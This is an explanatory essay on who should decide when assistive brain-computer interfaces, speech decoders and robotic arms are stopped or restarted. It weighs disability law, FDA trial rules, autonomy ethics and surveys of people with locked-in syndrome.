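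Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. A court or hospital in a country that has ratified the convention therefore shouldn't reject a user's refusal merely because a speech decoder produced the words. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention went further and said that poor decision-making ability can never justify denying someone legal capacity. Its interpretation isn't binding, and many countries still let others decide for a person who can't make a particular decision.

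The convention, to which the UK and the EU are both parties, binds governments but has limited force against companies. States must "urge" private services to be accessible, which is weaker than requiring it. Britain's Equality Act requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. A user like Esser could argue that this includes keeping a voice running during an appeal, though it is unclear whether a court would agree.

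The United States signed the convention in 2009 but never ratified it. Its Americans with Disabilities Act requires hospitals and many other services to communicate effectively with disabled people. A hospital might have to provide a letter board or an interpreter, but it generally doesn't have to supply personal equipment such as a wheelchair or hearing aid. It probably doesn't have to supply a working brain implant either.

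UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy, freedom of thought and informed consent. Governments have to submit it to their competent authorities, normally within a year, but they don't have to turn it into law. A user couldn't rely on it alone to make a company restore a decoder or switch one off.

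### Access after a trial, and the right to repair

The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of ethics for medical research, covers what happens to participants after a trial. Before the trial starts, sponsors and researchers must arrange for participants to keep receiving an intervention if it proves beneficial and reasonably safe and they still need it. The sponsor, a health system or a government can provide it. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must be told about the arrangements when they consent.

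This is stricter than the practice Bassil and Jongsma found among Dutch committees. Under the new wording, leaving out access after the trial would need a committee's approval. But a participant can't usually sue under the declaration. US rules don't adopt this duty for foreign trials either. According to eCFR, a company that wants to use foreign data in an application to the FDA must show that the trial followed "good clinical practice". The definition covers ethics review, consent and participants' safety, but doesn't expressly require access after the trial.

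Colorado's right-to-repair law for powered wheelchairs, in force since January 2023, gives owners an enforceable right to get parts, tools, documentation and embedded software from manufacturers on fair terms. Manufacturers must give independent repairers the same access, so someone whose chair won't start may not have to wait for an authorised dealer. The law doesn't determine who can stop a chair, and it doesn't cover brain implants.

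A similar law for speech decoders would also have to cover the model trained on the user's brain activity.

### China and the new laws on brain data

China's regulator approved Neuracle's invasive brain-computer interface (BCI) for clinical use in March 2026, the first such approval in the world, according to *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026). The approval alone doesn't settle whether the patient, the hospital or the company controls the off switch.

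Three other Chinese measures cover BCIs, but none is a general law giving users a right to stop an implant or keep it running. Ethics guidelines from 2024 advise researchers on consent and ethical review, an official plan from 2025 promotes the industry, and a standard that took effect in January 2026 defines technical terms for BCI medical devices.

Elsewhere, legislators have mostly focused on data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana followed in 2025. These laws may help someone who objects to how a company uses recordings of their brain, but they don't stop the company from ending the service that turns those recordings into speech.

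### When a regulator halts the trial

Suppose Ruth, a woman with advanced ALS, speaks through an implanted BCI in a US trial. She can no longer use an eye tracker, and at night she uses the BCI to ask for airway suctioning. A participant at another hospital develops a serious infection around the socket in his skull, and the FDA puts the trial on hold.

According to NIH, nobody new may join a study during a hold, but people already enrolled should receive appropriate monitoring and treatment for their safety. Ruth's doctors should therefore keep checking her socket and treat any infection. It is less clear whether somebody may still plug in the cables each morning so that she can talk. That depends largely on how the FDA words the hold.

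Turning off her decoder might do little to protect her, because the socket stays in her skull either way, although handling the socket every day could add to the risk of infection.

In an emergency, US rules let researchers depart from a trial's plan without the FDA's prior approval to protect a participant's "life or physical well-being", according to the eCFR. They must report the departure within five working days. This exception could cover a call for suctioning on the first night of the hold. It is harder to apply to a need that returns every night, and harder still to a conversation with her daughter. If the FDA withdraws its approval, researchers may no longer have a plan to depart from.

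Ruth's doctors could seek another kind of permission, such as a "treatment" exemption, which allows some patients outside a trial to use an experimental device. It is ordinarily available only after all the trials have finished, unless the patient is likely to die within months without early treatment. The sponsor must also be actively seeking approval to sell the device, which a university team might not be doing, and the FDA can refuse or cancel the exemption if it has withdrawn approval for the trial. Compassionate use may suit Ruth better. The FDA considers it for individual patients who have a serious illness and no good alternative, but she would need the agency's agreement and the sponsor's cooperation.

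| Question | What the rules provide | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| Can surgeons implant the device in anyone else? | Not during the hold | Safety |
| Will doctors keep checking Ruth's socket? | They should | Safety |
| Can she leave the trial? | Yes, but nobody then has to maintain her decoder | Her freedom to refuse research |
| Must hospital staff find some way to communicate with her? | Yes, under US disability law | Her voice, though not the BCI |
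| Can she use the BCI to call for suctioning? | Perhaps, under the emergency exception | Safety |
| Can she use it for ordinary conversation? | No rule decides; it depends on the hold's terms or special permission | Undecided |
| Can she argue against withdrawal at a hearing? | Only the sponsor has a right to the hearing | Undecided |
| When must the trial restart or close? | The rule on restarting sets no deadline | Undecided |

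The outcome looks worse if the FDA acts because the sponsor ignored the agency's letters. Ruth could lose her voice even though nobody thinks her implant is dangerous, and she could not correct the sponsor's mistake.

If she lived in the Netherlands, which has ratified the disability convention, she could argue that the regulator had to consider her right to communicate. That would strengthen her case, but the convention doesn't specify how to weigh the risk of infection against that right. The Declaration of Helsinki might not help her, because it provides for continued access only to interventions that proved reasonably safe, and the hold would cast doubt on the device's safety.

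US rules already allow a better order. The FDA can approve a trial with modifications, and a sponsor can stop only the part that creates the risk. An order could ban new operations, let existing participants continue if they agree after hearing about the infection, and set a date for review. Researchers could write such a plan into the protocol before the first operation. Xing and colleagues propose recording a tested fallback for each participant before implantation. For Ruth, that might be a letter board operated by a care partner, if she could still make a movement that the care partner could read.

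## Should the user always have the last word?

The law leaves much of Ruth's case open, and ethicists haven't settled it either. In 2016, Kellmeyer and colleagues observed that nobody had developed criteria for when people should be able to override medical devices and when devices should override people. Richter made the same observation ten years later, in a paper that treats autonomy as the foundation for judging BCIs.

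Richter sorts decisions into three levels. At the operational level, a system chooses the means to a goal that somebody else has set, as when software helps a person with ALS select letters. At the strategic level, it chooses or ranks goals within limits, as a depression implant does in deciding when its user's mood needs treatment. Only people can decide at the moral level, where someone adopts a principle as their own reason for acting. Patients may delegate operational and strategic decisions if this preserves or increases their autonomy. For strategic decisions, they must also be able to "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" what the device does.

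The device should act by itself when a decision is urgent and the patient has no time to gather the facts, especially if someone's safety is at stake. Patients should be able to override it when they can inform themselves and understand the consequences.

This is a start, but it isn't specific enough for an engineer to build a device from. Richter doesn't specify how urgent a decision has to be, how much information is enough or who judges that. Because the four conditions for delegation are joined by "or", a user could meet them just by understanding why a robotic arm is heading for a hot stove, even if they couldn't stop it. Delegation should always require that the user be able to interrupt the device.

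Richter's paper sets two standards for refusal. Following the ethicist Frederic Gilbert, Richter holds that patients must be able to deactivate an implant at any time, but he says they must be well informed to override a single intervention. A patient could therefore switch the implant off without explaining why, but might have to show that she understood a single dose before refusing it. Richter says little about when a clinician or a company may overrule the patient, and he accepts that researchers still have to develop criteria for assessing real cases.

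### The case for the user

A user who loses her voice has to live without it, which is a good reason to let her decide which risks to take to keep it. Zhao and Lin apply this view to removing implants, and Gilbert applies it to switching them off. The view has older roots in disability advocacy. In 1972 the American Robert Perske wrote about the "dignity of risk", arguing that people who protect disabled adults from every danger also keep them from an ordinary life. Other adults ride motorcycles without first convincing a clinician that they have thought through the risk. On this view, a user may eat alone with a feeding robot, or keep a decoder with a known fault, if she is the person in danger.

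Users also know things that engineers and clinicians don't. *Locked Out* (Johansson, Soekadar and Clausen, 2017) cites a study in which people with access to both a BCI and an eye tracker preferred the eye tracker because it was faster, more accurate and less tiring. Johansson and colleagues knew of no project at the time that explicitly used such preferences to design the next generation of communication BCIs.

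One objection is that users may decide based on false hopes. Nguyen (2025) surveyed 32 disabled adults in Europe about an imaginary BCI trial in *A Disability-Centered Approach to Research Ethics of Emerging Technology*. A worrying number confused taking part in an experiment with receiving treatment, including some who already had good support. The sample is small, and people may think harder about a real operation than an imaginary one. But even if the mistake is common, it calls for a better explanation before surgery and doesn't give somebody else the right to decide.

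People can decide for themselves without doing everything alone, which answers another objection, that nobody who depends on other people can really have the last word. Sample, Aunos and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–computer interfaces and personhood*, describe a man with advanced ALS who turned down a BCI for talking to his wife because, he said, after 58 years of marriage she knew what he was going to say anyway. Another man had learned to communicate through a BCI but gave it up when he moved to a nursing home, where he had no family to talk to.

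Courts have sometimes trusted a computer more than a human helper to convey what a person wants. Sample and colleagues describe two Spaniards with severe paralysis who went to court, in 2000 and 2006, to regain the right to vote. One had regained the use of a finger and won his case because he could type on a computer. The other could communicate only by blinking to a human helper, and the court refused, apparently because it worried that a helper might manipulate the answer. A language model can also change what somebody says, so it would be fairer to test both methods than to assume that the computer is neutral.

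Having the last word also takes effort. Kögel and Wolbring (2020) interviewed nine disabled people who had used BCIs, mostly without implants, for *What It Takes to Be a Pioneer*. A man they call Wolfgang said he had to "fight" for every letter. Another, Rudi, was exhausted after training and found it especially hard not to think, which some of his commands required. If either man had to approve a robot's every movement, he might have no energy left to use it. Users should therefore be able to hand over routine decisions and take them back later.

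### When may a clinician overrule the user?

Leaving a decision to someone who can't understand or weigh it gives them little freedom. A confused patient who asks a nurse to disconnect her only means of calling for help may be horrified the next day. A clinician who overrides such a request may be protecting the patient's own wishes. The doctors of the manic Dutch man acted on this view when they turned down his stimulation before asking what he wanted.

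The argument for overruling the user is weaker when the clinician has no reason to doubt the user's capacity and is only worried about the outcome. Doctors generally have to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment even if the person will die without it. It would be odd to give users of a robotic arm less freedom. Grave danger can justify acting before asking the user, but only for as long as it takes to find out whether the user can decide.

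Clinicians may also misjudge what a user has to lose. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, though most can still move their eyes. Johansson and colleagues collected accounts from the few who have written about it. Staff on Julia Tavalaro's ward called her "the vegetable" for more than six years. Others describe being left in cold baths, or having somebody turn off the television during an important football match. These accounts show how easily staff can overrule someone who can't object, often without noticing, but they can't show how common such treatment is, because people who manage to publish a memoir are unusual.

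Johansson and colleagues also cite a survey of 154 German neurologists. Of these, 10% thought doctors should always limit life-sustaining treatment for people with locked-in syndrome, 81% thought they should in certain circumstances, and 9% thought they never should. The 81% is hard to interpret because the circumstances could include the patient refusing treatment. The 10% is more troubling because "always" would include patients who want to live.

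### How people with locked-in syndrome rate their lives

Many people with locked-in syndrome are more content than outsiders expect. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and Ledoux (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 72% of the 65 people surveyed said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But 40% were dissatisfied with their social participation, 58% wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia.

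In *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), the French researchers Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed 67 people, then surveyed 39 of them again six years later. Nearly three quarters of those 39 reported a stable or better quality of life, and the severity of their disability at the start didn't predict the result. The 28 who were missing from the second survey may have fared worse.

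It is less certain how far the people around them misjudge their well-being. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 people in Poland who were locked in by ALS and asked their caregivers to guess the answers. The caregivers clearly overestimated how depressed the patients were. They also rated the patients' quality of life lower than the patients did, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The summary's claim that caregivers significantly underestimated patients' well-being is therefore true only of the depression scores.

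All 19 would choose the same life-sustaining treatment again. For 17, this included a ventilator connected through the windpipe. Twelve had received it in an emergency, seven of them with no information beforehand. Yet eight rated their quality of life below the midpoint of the scale, and about a quarter had clinically relevant depression. All 19 had a live-in caregiver, and the researchers had contacted 103 households to find them. People with less support might have given more negative answers.

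Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and similarly found that most patients reported reasonable well-being, while caregivers and professionals tended to rate it lower. In the two studies where the review directly compares patients' and relatives' ratings, the differences were not significant. The review gives the share of patients who had thought about suicide or euthanasia as between 27% and 68%, but the higher figure seems to be a mistake, because the review's table lists 68% as the share of people in the French survey who had *never* had suicidal thoughts.

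A clinician can't tell from these averages how one patient feels. Someone may be happy and still refuse resuscitation, as many people in the French survey apparently did. The patient's earlier statements may not be a reliable guide either. According to *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury*, people who decide for a patient may rely on standards that the patient held before the injury and has since changed. To find out, a clinician has to ask the patient now, with any decoder left on.

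### The case for the operator

An operator can see dangers that no individual user could. When 13 people reported that their stimulators had switched off, Abbott could work out that everyone else with that model might be at risk of the same failure. An operator may also be the only party able to act quickly when someone uses a cloned voice to defraud a stranger. In its terms, ElevenLabs reserves the right to suspend accounts. US rules require a trial's sponsor to end any part of the trial that poses an unreasonable risk.

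The operator has its own money and reputation to protect, and it doesn't have to live without the device. It might call a system unsafe when the real problem is the cost of supporting it. The user's consent should therefore carry more weight when the user is the only person in danger. In that case, the operator should explain the fault, offer a repair and let the user choose. If the fault endangers other people, the operator may stop the function that causes the danger without the user's consent.

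Trials are a partial exception. A sponsor that keeps supplying an experimental device exposes participants to its risks, so it has some responsibility even when they are willing to accept them. That could justify stopping new implant surgeries at a lower level of risk than would justify turning off an implant that someone already uses to speak.

The most serious objection to letting the operator shut down a speech decoder is that a user who can communicate only through the device can't contest the decision. Once the decoder is off, she can't explain that the company has misunderstood the fault or that she needs to call for suctioning at night, and her silence could look like acceptance. The operator should hear from her before shutting it down. If the shutdown can't wait, the operator should leave her a basic way to answer, such as a small vocabulary that runs without the faulty component.

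Each user could also name someone in advance to speak for her. The operator would have to notify that person immediately of any shutdown, and he or she could demand a review. This is weaker protection than hearing from the user directly, because a representative may not know what she would say about a problem they have never discussed. It works best as a way to get her device back so that she can speak for herself.

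### When should the software act alone?

Software's one clear advantage over people is speed. The feeding robot's designers relied on this when they made the arm halt if it lost contact with its stop button. Richter's emergency rule supports the same approach, but only when no person has time to decide.

The usual objection is that software doesn't understand the situation. In Richter's example, a smart home that detects falls might mistake grandchildren jumping around for an elderly resident falling and call an ambulance. A robotic arm could similarly mistake a hug for a collision. It is therefore safer to let software make only a few emergency decisions that lead to a safe state the user has agreed to in advance. The software should hand control back as soon as a person can respond.

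### Testing the four positions

The four positions would lead to different decisions in the following three cases. In the first, a user's robotic arm is about to hit a visitor. In the second, Ruth's decoder says something vile to a care assistant, and it isn't clear whether she meant it. In the third, Ruth refuses an update that would fix a safety fault in her decoder.

| Who has the last word | Arm about to hit a visitor | Decoder says abusive words | Ruth refuses a safety update |
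|---|---|---|---|
| User | Stops the arm, if there is time | Stops the voice, withdraws the words or stands by them | Keeps the old version |
| Clinician, if capacity is in doubt or grave harm is near | Probably isn't there | May step in if the words are a sign of illness | May authorise the update if Ruth can't weigh the decision |
| Operator, if the system is faulty or endangers others | Disables the arm afterwards | May suspend the voice | May install the update or shut the decoder down |
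| Software, if nobody can respond in time | Brakes before contact | Can block listed words, but can't tell what she meant | Has no reason to act, because people have time to decide |

### An arm about to hit a visitor

If the arm is 40 cm from the visitor's face and moving towards it at 50 cm a second (invented figures), it will arrive in 0.8 seconds. Once Harrell has noticed a problem, his gaze selection takes another 0.5 to 1 second, and the implant that recognised spoken commands was slower. The user would usually be too late, so the software should brake.

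Perske's argument doesn't help the user here, because the visitor bears the risk. The stop is also justified whether or not the user intended the blow. If the arm is malfunctioning, the user will be glad it stopped. If the user is angry and trying to hit the visitor, the visitor still has a right not to be hit.

A visitor should also be able to stop an assistive robotic arm. A button on the arm would let anybody nearby do this, as on a factory robot. A care partner might misuse the button to end a meal early, but the user could restart the arm afterwards.

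A ban on all contact would be too strict, because people use their arms to touch each other. The software could instead limit speed and force near a person and allow contact when both people want it. The user might then be able to hold a grandchild's hand without the software treating the contact as an emergency.

Later, if the logs show signs of a fault that could recur, the operator may disable the arm's movement until somebody has repaired the fault. The operator would have no reason to disable a speech decoder that runs on the same computer.

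### Words the user may not have meant

Two kinds of control matter when Ruth's decoder insults the care assistant. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish executory control, which protects the voluntariness of speech, from guidance control, which helps make its meaning accurate. Ruth may have meant to speak but lacked guidance control, so the language model changed a mild complaint into an insult. She may have lacked executory control, so the decoder voiced a private thought she never meant to share. Or she may have had both kinds of control and meant the insult.

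The user of a speech decoder needs a way to cut off a sentence while it is still playing. Maslen and Rainey argue for a separate "no-go" command in speech brain-computer interfaces. When software has taken over part of the process, speech may continue after the user has stopped trying to produce it, so the user can't reliably veto a sentence just by stopping.

Afterwards, somebody should ask Ruth what happened, ideally through a signal that doesn't depend on the decoder. If she has no such signal, the assistant could ask both "Did you mean to say that?" and "Was that a mistake?" on several occasions. A "yes" to both would reveal a decoder that tends to produce "yes". Consistent answers would be better evidence of what she meant, but not proof.

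If Ruth says she didn't mean to say the words, her research team should check the decoder and let her keep using it in the meantime. If she did mean to say them, the assistant can object, leave the room once Ruth is safe, or complain to their employer, as they could with anyone else who was abusive. Turning off the decoder would punish Ruth in a way that nobody could punish a person with a natural voice, and would leave her unable to apologise.

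Her clinician has little reason to intervene, because rudeness isn't evidence of incapacity. A sudden change in how she speaks might justify examining her, but not silencing her before the examination.

A company might feel safer if it blocked all abusive language, but as Joyce Esser found, such rules can also block affectionate swearing. The operator has a stronger case if someone uses the voice for fraud or credible threats, though blocking phone calls to strangers might then be enough. Software could offer a filter, but it can't determine whether Ruth meant what she said.

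### A user who refuses a safety update

Suppose the fault in Ruth's decoder occasionally silences it for several minutes. The update would fix this, but it would also replace the decoder she has practised with, and installing it would leave her without a voice for a day. She refuses the update because an earlier one made her speech less accurate for weeks.

The user may be making a mistake by refusing the update, since a silent spell at night could be fatal. But the update also has risks, and she knows better than anyone how the last one affected her. Her refusal isn't evidence that she lacks capacity. Her clinician would need other evidence, such as that she was repeatedly unable to understand what the fault could do to her. The operator could make the update easier to accept by testing the new decoder on her recordings, installing it on a spare computer first and promising to restore the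 old version if she wanted it. A bedside alarm might deal with the danger at night whichever decoder she chose.

The user shouldn't have the last word if a fault endangers others. If an intruder could use her speech decoder to reach other patients' implants, her consent wouldn't cover the risk to them. The operator could then disconnect the decoder from the internet without her agreement. It could keep running locally, so she would lose remote support but could still use it to speak. If a robotic arm sometimes failed to stop when someone pressed its stop button, the operator might have to disable it until the user accepted the repair.

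None of this justifies installing the update automatically while she sleeps. People have time to discuss it, and it would be frightening to wake up with a decoder that no longer worked for her.

The operator could reasonably object that it can't support every old version forever. Engineers leave, components become unavailable, and each extra version costs money to test. Ruth's refusal doesn't oblige the operator to maintain her preferred version indefinitely. It could set an end date for support, give her plenty of notice and help her prepare a fallback. But ending support is different from sending a command that disables a working decoder. If she understands the risk and nobody else is in danger, she should be allowed to keep using it.

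### Who may switch it back on?

It is easier to let other people stop a device if they can't also keep it off. A care partner who stops a robotic arm during a meal may have seen a danger that the user missed, and a mistaken stop does little harm if the user can restart the arm a few seconds later. If only the care partner can restart it, a mistaken stop can end the meal. The power to stop a device and the power to restart it should therefore often belong to different people.

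Some exceptions are justified. After an arm has injured somebody, the user may not know whether the fault is still there, so an engineer should have to confirm the repair before the arm moves again, and should have a deadline for doing so. Someone whom stimulation has made manic can't safely have sole control over turning it back up. In these cases the other party's authority should last only as long as the reason for it, and the decision should return to the user once the engineer has repaired the arm or the patient has regained capacity.

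The appropriate default also depends on what has stopped. The table gives one reasonable division.

| Function | Who may stop it | Who decides whether to restart it | What happens if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of a robotic arm | User, anyone nearby, software; operator if a fault endangers others | User, once an engineer has confirmed any necessary repair | It stays still |
| Speech decoder | User; operator only to prevent serious harm to others | User | It comes back on |
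| Adaptive changes in brain stimulation | User or clinician; software if the signal is faulty | User, or clinician while the user lacks capacity | Steady stimulation continues at an agreed setting |

Wheelchairs need different treatment from arms. A stop button that strangers can press could leave a wheelchair user stranded in the road, and strangers already grab some users' chairs without asking. Automatic braking before a collision may be justified, but the user should normally be the only person who can stop the chair by command.

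Having the right to restart a device is also different from being physically able to restart it. Harrell can decide that he wants his BCI on, but his wife has to connect it. She shouldn't be able to veto his use of it because she dislikes what he says, but he can't reasonably demand that she set it up every morning for the rest of his life, whatever her health. At least one other person should know how to connect him, so that he can still speak when she needs a rest.

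Even a generous right to restart the device may be useless to people who can't speak without it, because they can't ask for the restart. Anyone who stops a speech decoder over the user's objection should therefore have to set an end time, perhaps an hour later. The decoder would restart at that time unless they gave the user's representative a specific reason to extend the stop. If the hardware has to be reconnected by a person, whoever decides to stop the decoder should arrange for that person as part of the decision.
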